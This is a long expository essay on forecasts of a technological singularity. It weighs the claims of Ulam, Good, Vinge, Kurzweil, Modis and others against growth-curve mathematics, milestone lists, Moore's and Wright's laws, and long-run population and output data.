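# Forecasts of accelerating technological growth: the evidence, and its cataclysmic and redemptive readings

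## What the forecasts claim, and the growth curves behind them

Forecasters of accelerating technological growth claim that new technology is arriving at an increasing pace, and that if the pace keeps increasing, people may lose the ability to predict or direct what follows. Mathematicians began making such forecasts in the 1950s, and computer scientists, economists and company executives took them up later. Many writers call the expected period the singularity, a term from mathematics for a point at which a formula stops giving finite values. In most recent versions, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the acceleration, because machines that can do the work of inventors could also invent better machines. Critics reply that fast growth tends to run into limits. The dispute has long since spread beyond the specialist literature, and in 2026 some heads of AI companies declared that the singularity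 had already begun.

### Four claims that travel together

People who talk about the singularity usually have several of these claims in mind at once:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating.
2. It will go on accelerating.
3. People will lose the power to direct it.
4. The outcome will be terrible, or wonderful.

Each of these claims can be true without the next. Progress may have sped up for two centuries and now be about to level off. It may keep speeding up while governments and companies still decide which inventions get built. People could also lose control of technology and end up in an ordinary economy that nobody directs and that works about as well as the present one.

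People could lose control of machines even if technological progress does not accelerate. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a case in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People barely notice small improvements in feeble machines, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. When machine ability passes through the fairly narrow range of human ability, the change looks sudden, even though machines are improving at the same rate as before.

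On the cataclysmic reading, accelerating technology ends in ruin or human extinction, and on the redemptive reading, it frees people from disease, scarcity or death. End-times (or eschatological) framing presents the predicted change as a final, total and destined turning point in history. A forecaster can hold either reading without that framing, for instance by estimating the probability of extinction and asking how to lower it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. He derives both from the same argument about machine intelligence, which by itself does not support one reading over the other.

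### Ulam, Good and Vinge

The best-known early statement is a single sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died in February 1957. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. Ulam did not date the conversation or record who said what. The sentence does not mention thinking machines or indicate whether the change would be welcome. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it neither settles on a value nor simply heads to infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam had this meaning in mind, but if he did, he was describing unpredictability more than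 speed.

Ulam wrote that von Neumann's deep knowledge of history led him to forecast by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. The method worked well for him before and during the Second World War. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and Ulam noted with relief that he was wrong.

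The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers, for one, ends his quotation just before that condition. Still, Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

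Good's argument does not depend on any historical trend. Even if progress had been flat for a thousand years, the loop could start once somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: there will be machines more intelligent than any human, and if there are, there will be machines far more intelligent still. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is a claim about how much each generation of machines improves the next. That may vary with the work the machines take over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production.

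The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

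Vinge made all four claims, and he argued separately for the loss of control. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He was less certain about the outcome. He counted extinction among the possibilities, but he also imagined a universe of "benevolent gods" and held that people could still influence the starting conditions. If the forecast failed, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. He thought this period would probably seem like a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

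### Three versions that conflict

By the 2000s the word had so many senses that Sandberg could list nine. The most useful classification is a shorter one by Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It distinguishes three schools and gives each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies will arrive. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns belongs to this school. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim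 is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. Good's intelligence-explosion school centers on the feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. On this view, intelligence then rises far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits, and the rise need not follow a smooth curve.

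The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity on chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster contradicts the event-horizon school by predicting at all. He also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to outpace the old curve once machines do the designing. Those two schools also conflict with each other, because the claim that intelligence will rise rapidly and stop only at physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

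Yudkowsky lists himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, but his distinctions hold up, and they matter when weighing evidence. A long, smooth trend in the price of computing supports the school of accelerating change. It gives little support to a sudden explosion, and its precision does not carry over to an argument about unpredictable minds. Yudkowsky also complained about a fourth meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism". He attributed it to people who have heard that some enthusiasts expect something huge, know none of the three arguments, and dismiss the idea as a religion for geeks.

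### Three growth curves

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve. Here, y is the quantity that grows, such as economic output, and dy/dt is the speed at which it grows.

Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate:

dy/dt = r·y, with the solution y = y₀·e^(r·t)

Here y₀ is the starting level and r the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/r, whatever level y has reached. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years for as long as the rate holds. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, compares this kind of growth to a bank account that earns interest. Any two stretches of the curve of equal length have the same shape apart from scale, so no date on it is special, and the "knee" where growth seems to take off depends on the choice of axes. Vinge was using "exponential" loosely when he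 wrote of an "exponential runaway".

Hyperbolic growth means that the percentage rate itself rises with the level reached. The simplest case is

dy/dt = k·y², with the solution y = 1/(1/y₀ − k·t)

An equation like this can arise when a larger economy supports more inventors and their inventions enlarge the economy further. With k = 0.02 and a starting output of y = 1, growth begins at 2% a year, as in the exponential case, but rises to 4% when y reaches 2 and 16% when y reaches 8. Output reaches 2 at year 25, 4 at year 37.5 and 8 at year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times (25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on) add up to 50 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output.

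Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" with the same arithmetic, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of a designer's working time, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

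Logistic growth begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. Growth in absolute terms is fastest when y is half of K, and then it slows. Sandberg applies the equation to knowledge, with K as everything there is to find out. If nature holds a finite stock of useful facts, new ones get harder to find as the stock runs down. Some writers have used "singularity" for the midpoint of this curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Yudkowsky objects that this definition only identifies a moment and gives no reason to care about it.

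All three curves in the table start at y = 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 2.04 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8.00 | 2.27 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |

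After ten years the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 3%. An observer whose measurements are accurate to within 5% could not tell whether growth would continue steadily, reach infinity in forty years or level off. The exponential and logistic columns stay within 2% of each other for 25 years. Real cases are harder because the observer has to estimate r, k and K from the same data, and each formula can be adjusted somewhat to fit them. The ceiling is especially hard to estimate because it barely affects the early figures. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about which curve is right, and a forecaster who extends a curve is relying on some further reason to think the mechanism will last.

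### What it means when a formula reaches infinity

Sandberg describes both steady and runaway growth with the equation dX/dt = g·X^φ, where X is the growing quantity, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly past growth feeds further growth. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, X still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date.

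That date is very sensitive to φ. Starting from X = 1, X reaches infinity after 1/((φ − 1)·g) years. With g at 0.02, that takes 50 years if φ is 2, as in the worked example, 100 years if φ is 1.5, and 500 years if φ is 1.1. A forecaster who uses such a formula to name a year for the singularity is claiming to know φ precisely, but the table shows that the data can barely distinguish a φ of 2 from a φ of 1.

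No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Some economists have therefore concluded that equations with φ above 1 must be wrong, and have built their models to exclude them. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, because a model can describe growth accurately for a long time before it stops applying, and nobody expects other simplified models to hold for ever. He quotes a view from the physics of critical points that a mathematical singularity is an idealisation signalling an abrupt change of regime in the real system.

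In the worked example, output is 50 at year 49 and is growing at a rate of 100% a year. At year 49.9 it is 500 and is growing at a rate of 1,000% a year. Long before year 50, something the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to build a factory or the supply of energy, would have to slow growth. The model must therefore fail by year 50, but this doesn't imply that any particular event happens that year. We also can't tell from the equation how high growth would climb before the model fails, or what would happen afterwards.

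Felten doubts that the question arises. He writes that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the post, noting that annual human population growth rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1%, then to 1%. He agreed that rates cannot rise forever and that progress will almost certainly slow before it reaches any fundamental limit, but he asked whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before it slows. If rates rose very much, he thought, most people would call it a singularity, whether or not growth stayed finite.

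## Lists of milestones and the performance of single technologies

The inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil has done more than anyone to graph the claim that progress is accelerating. He presented this pattern, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, in a book in 1999, argued for it in an essay in 2001 and a longer book in 2005, and restated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. Some of his evidence comes from lists of great events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, that seem to follow one another ever faster. The rest comes from measurements of particular technologies, above all the price of computing. The lists cover far more history, but somebody has to choose which events count as great, and most of the criticism starts with that choice.

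### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, and that this feedback makes its rate of progress rise exponentially. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand. Later engineers worked on computers that filled in many details of the next design. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

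Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits. He argues that a different one then takes over and growth continues. He applies the same law to biology and technology, which he regards as a single process, with cells, DNA, human hands and machines as successive stages.

Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019, but he argued that computing would keep growing because new methods replace exhausted ones. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used five methods in turn: mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This succession is decent evidence that a sixth method may come, but it doesn't show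 when. Kurzweil defends the timing separately, by examining physical limits and candidate technologies.

For technology as a whole, he claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can reproduce this figure by counting each decade at the rate reached at its end. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is just under 15,000. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, which is what lists of milestones attempt to do.

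### The milestone chart

The best-known chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots the number of years from each event to the next against the number of years since the event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. About two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web.

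Such a line is easy to produce. Suppose a chronicler lists events that happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years before the present. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so plotting the gaps against those ages on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. A chronicler writing in 2026 would list events from 1026, 1926, 2016 and 2025. Another writing in 1800 would get the same line from events in 800, 1700, 1790 and 1799.

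The line also represents hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. If the gaps between events are proportional to their age, the number of events per year rises without limit as age approaches zero, at whatever date the chronicler calls the present. Kevin Drum, a Washington Monthly writer who accepted most of the book's argument, noticed in September 2005 that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

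Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, turned this into a general objection. Someone like Benjamin Franklin who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then, and someone in 3006 will conclude the same about their own time. Kelly did not test this, but it can be tested with the milestone dates that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil reprinted. The table divides each gap between milestones by the age of the earlier one. A roughly constant ratio means a roughly straight line on the chart.

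| Milestone | Years to next milestone | Gap ÷ age, seen from 2000 | Gap ÷ age, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Democracy, city-states | 997 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 901 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Renaissance, printing | 316 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

On a chart that spans about ten powers of ten, the difference between 0.4 and 0.9 is barely visible. An observer in 1800 would have drawn a line about as straight as Kurzweil's, and it would have pointed to 1800. Kelly is right that the chart cannot show that our time is special.

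*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* more carefully estimates the infinite point from the data and gets dates near 2029 and 2027. The difficulty remains, because if each gap is half as long as the one before, all the gaps still to come add up to the length of the latest gap. The infinite point then always falls soon after the latest entry on the list.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot continue into the future, and that the chart was only meant to show that acceleration had occurred. A forecast, he argued, needs a linear time axis and a check that the technologies involved will not saturate. He also denied predicting anything infinite. He is right about the axes, but this means the chart cannot be used for forecasting.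 It can still serve as evidence of past acceleration if the choice of events is sound.

### Who chose the events

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. The chart's level of detail also varies. The whole Cambrian explosion, in which most of the major animal body plans appeared, is a single entry, while the computer and the personal computer have separate entries. A paleontologist could split the Cambrian explosion into dozens of events, and a historian in the distant future might merge the two computer entries.

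Kurzweil had already argued in his book that the line does not depend on his own selection, because fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, give the same picture. Modis, who had collected most of the lists, denied in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that they were independent. One had come to him without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Twelve others had heavily influenced both, and the fifteenth was an average he had computed from thirteen of the rest. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole span with its own dates.

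Even fifteen independent lists would reflect the viewpoint of one period, because all their compilers lived at about the same time. Combining the lists averages out disagreements over dates but cannot remove a tendency that all the compilers share, such as remembering recent events in more detail.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility about a pattern of his own. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) found that the intervals between the great turning points of human history keep halving and converge around 2040. Writing, for example, appeared about 64 lifetimes of 80 years before that date. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. He then suggested that people and history books may devote equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. Suppose a history book gives one chapter to the last 40 years, one to the 80 years before that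 and one to the preceding 160, and each chapter features one event. The featured events will cluster toward the present even if notable events have always happened at the same rate. The abstract of Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* ends with the same question, which he leaves open.

Acceleration may still be real, and few people would deny that technology changed faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth. But the habits of people who compile milestone lists could produce a chart that shows acceleration whether or not it happened, so evidence for acceleration has to come from things people can count without first judging how important they are.

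### Modis and Huebner expect a slowdown

Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the milestones that Kurzweil used. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones on his final list were equally important, which gives

ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap in years. "Complexity" is therefore just the inverse of the gap, and nobody measures it separately. Modis asked whether it rises exponentially from one milestone to the next or follows a bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper first published in 2022, reports that both curves fit comparably well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest data point. Their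 forecasts are very different.

| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential forecast was for five milestones by 2021, but Modis found none. He saw many smaller advances but nothing comparable to the internet, the discovery of DNA's structure or nuclear energy. Although Kurzweil could answer that he never endorsed this curve, his own claim that the rate doubles every decade leads to a similar number. On Modis's list, the milestone before the internet dates from about 1950. If one milestone came in the 45 years to 1995 and the rate then kept doubling every decade, about five more should have come in the next 26 years.

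The count's weakness is that it depends on who decides what qualifies as a milestone. Someone who included smartphones, gene editing and reusable rockets would come closer to five, and no agreed rule excludes them. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) changed his own count by treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than his logistic curve had forecast. One milestone by 2023 is still far fewer than five by 2021, so the exponential curve remains less accurate than the logistic one. Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052 and the one after that around 2085 to 2092. His new data include 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

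His forecast of declining complexity has less support than the quality of his fits suggests. He cannot yet calculate AI's value on the curve, because it depends on when the next milestone arrives. The latest value he can calculate, for the internet, lies just before the peak, so all thirteen data points are on the rising side. The predicted decline comes from his choice of a curve that must fall after its peak.

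Modis takes the memory problem seriously. He once asked whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would think Facebook as important as the internet. In his 2025 paper he answers that the most important events are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for events of similar importance to have been forgotten. This is a fair answer to the objection that events have been forgotten, but it leaves a forecast for the next century based largely on six dates.

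Some of his other logistic curves can be checked against later data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of people in the United States, 67% in the European Union and 33% in the rest of the world, and expected about a decade of slow growth before any new wave. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 68% of the world's population was online in 2024. Since the United States and the European Union have only about a tenth of that population, use elsewhere must have reached nearly twice his ceiling. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. Nvidia's largest graphics chips, which are a different product from the Intel processors he tracked, went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022.

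Kurzweil's theory of replacement easily explains such misses, because a new method starts a new curve. Modis replies that a sequence of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. In his model, the small curves become shorter as the large one nears its ceiling. So when new products replace old ones ever more quickly, Kurzweil sees acceleration, while Modis sees a technology near its limit. Deciding between them would require knowing the large curve's ceiling, which is the hardest part of a logistic curve to estimate.

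The physicist Jonathan Huebner placed the slowdown much earlier. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he argued that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916. He got the earlier date by dividing the number of entries in a history of science and technology by world population, and the later one by dividing American patents by American population. Huebner's decline and Kurzweil's acceleration could both be true, because innovation per head can fall while total innovation rises. If the number of innovations per year doubles while the population quadruples, innovation per head falls by half.

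Huebner's count is also biased, because historians may not yet know which recent inventions will prove important. The arrival of capable AI systems after 2021 doesn't settle the matter, since a single milestone, however large, makes almost no difference to a count of thousands divided by eight billion people. Someone would have to repeat the whole count to update his result, preferably after a few decades.

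### Moore's law and Wright's law

Measurements of a single technology avoid much of this trouble, because a price or a transistor count doesn't depend on anyone's view of history. The most famous pattern of this kind is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The pattern then held for decades, sustained by a growing research effort.

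Moore's law describes the number of components per chip, while Kurzweil prefers to measure computing speed per dollar, which also reflects better designs and cheaper manufacturing. On that measure he found that doubling times had shrunk from three years to one, but they do not seem to have kept shrinking. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, compares his forecast of about 10¹⁶ operations per second for a fixed sum with his own later data, which fell short by a factor of about 100. At one doubling a year, that is a delay of six or seven years. The essay also notes that his 2024 book still relies on the growth of computing per dollar but avoids numerical predictions. The shortfall is compatible with rapid exponential growth, but the "double" exponential, in which doubling times keep shrinking, looks doubtful.

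As a general forecasting rule, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

c = c₀·e^(−m·t)

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₀ the starting cost and m the rate of decline. A rival rule goes back to the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who in 1936 described how the cost of aircraft fell as manufacturers built more of them. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever produced:

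c = c₁·x^(−w)

The constant c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. If w is 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

The two rules are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If x grows at a rate g, Wright's formula becomes a steady exponential decline at the rate w·g, which is what Moore's law describes. If total production doubles every three years, the 20% figure implies that costs fall by about 7% a year. If sales then slow so that doubling takes ten years, Wright's law predicts a fall of only about 2% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%. Under Wright's law, governments can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law its cost falls over time however much they buy.

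*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) is the best-known test of Wright's law and Moore's law. It fitted six rules to the earlier part of the cost and production records of 62 technologies, then compared their forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two made nearly the same predictions because production tended to grow exponentially. The result therefore can't show how much production experience lowers costs. Lower prices also increase sales, so the influence could run in the other direction.

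These records support the claim that many technologies improve at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades, so forecasters can use the past rate to make reasonable predictions. Over long periods, computer hardware has become cheaper by tens of percent a year, and many industrial chemicals by only a few percent. The records may overstate how fast technology in general improves, because people tend to keep long records of products that succeed.

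The choice of measure can also make a technology's progress look faster than it is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* complains that Kurzweil illustrates exponential progress in solar power with installed capacity rather than watts per dollar. Government subsidies can make installed capacity soar even in years when the panels barely improve. Wright's law links the two quantities, but they are still different.

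Kurzweil's general acceleration requires the percentage rate of improvement to rise across technology as a whole, so steady exponential growth in individual technologies does not amount to it. Rapid improvement in one field may do little for products that depend mostly on others. If computing makes up half the cost of a product and becomes free while the other costs stay the same, the product costs half as much as before, and further progress in computing can't make it any cheaper.

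## Population and output over the very long run

In November 1960, the journal Science published a population forecast by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The curve rises to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year.

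Economists keep returning to this failed forecast because its curve fitted so much of the past. Some found a similar curve in economic output, whose growth has slowed less than population growth, and their versions reach infinity around the middle of this century.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception, because people communicate. Communication lets them form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. If larger coalitions play better, the growth rate should rise with the population N:

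dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, and a, k and K are constants. The fit gave k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. Since k is almost 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, so it doubles each time that number halves.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race". He and his colleagues chose a Friday the thirteenth for doomsday, which suggests that they were at least partly joking. They argued seriously for population control, which would require cutting the average family to just over two children, and they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult.

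The table compares their formula with the estimates for years up to 1990 that the economist Michael Kremer compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and with rounded United Nations figures for later years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
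| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For thirty years after the forecast, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby wrote to Science in 1987 that population was still ahead of the forecast. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The two curves did not visibly diverge until around 2000.

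The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to the economist David Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Under the formula, the rate would have kept climbing, to 2.4% in 1985, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. But population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, so the slowdown did not show in population totals for a quarter of a century. A count in 1987 would still have supported the forecast, nearly twenty years after growth began to slow.

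The date was also less certain than the margin of 5.5 years suggests. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports that the formula still fits reasonably well if doomsday is set around 2100 and k is set to 1.17.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer replaced von Foerster's loose idea of coalitions with an economic mechanism. He assumed, like Thomas Malthus, that the level of technology limits population. When people invent a better plough, incomes rise above the level at which population stays constant. More children survive, more people share the same land, and incomes fall back. Better technology eventually supports more people at the old standard of living.

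He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Using an idea does not use it up, so one inventor's plough can help everybody. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together the two assumptions give

(growth rate of population) = g·p/(1 − α)

where p is population, g is research productivity per person, and α measures how strongly output responds to extra labour when land is fixed. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

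Ashraf and Galor (2011) found support for the Malthusian assumption that population growth absorbs the gains from better technology. In the centuries before 1500, technological improvements had no significant effect on income per head.

Kremer tested the combined prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, the population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in that rate. The 92% depends heavily on the fast growth of recent centuries. It fell to 62% when he gave more weight to longer periods, though the increase per billion people hardly changed. In three other sets of population estimates, growth also rose with population, by 0.50 to 0.82 percentage points per billion people.

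At today's population, the main regression predicts growth of more than 4% a year. The actual rate is about 0.9%.

Kremer's fuller model, in which population takes time to respond to higher incomes, explains the gap. While inventions come slowly, population growth keeps up with them and living standards barely change. As population grows, inventions come faster, until population can no longer grow fast enough to absorb the gains. Income per head then starts to rise permanently, and above a certain level richer people have fewer children. Higher wages mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children. Women's better opportunities outside the home have the same effect, and education also influences how many children people have.

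On this account, the acceleration of population growth eventually ends itself, without famine or overcrowding. Kremer already knew about the slowdown when he built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. Still, the slowdown has since continued, as he described. The United Nations estimates that women had about five children each in the 1960s and have just over two today. That is close to the family size von Foerster and his colleagues wanted, and it came about mostly because parents chose to have fewer children.

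The loop broke at one link. People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer produces extra people.

### Islands after the ice age

A trend over time could have many causes, so Kremer also compared regions that had developed in isolation. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If each region started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most potential inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, when European voyages renewed contact.

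| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | none | 0 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if size made no difference, the four regions that still had people would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

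Five regions make a small sample, and a large continent might advance faster for reasons other than its number of inventors, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's model also fits the quantities less well than the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density, it needs a growth effect about six times as strong as the one in his main regression, and even then it gives the Americas only a sixth of their estimated density. He attributes some of this to poor data and differences in land, and says the model may be too simple. I think the ranking is better evidence that small, isolated groups lose or lack technology than that the world's growth followed a hyperbola.

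### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The same history can look like a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted such curves to estimates of world output over two million years. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. He preferred a three-exponential version, which let each transition be abrupt or gradual.

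| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

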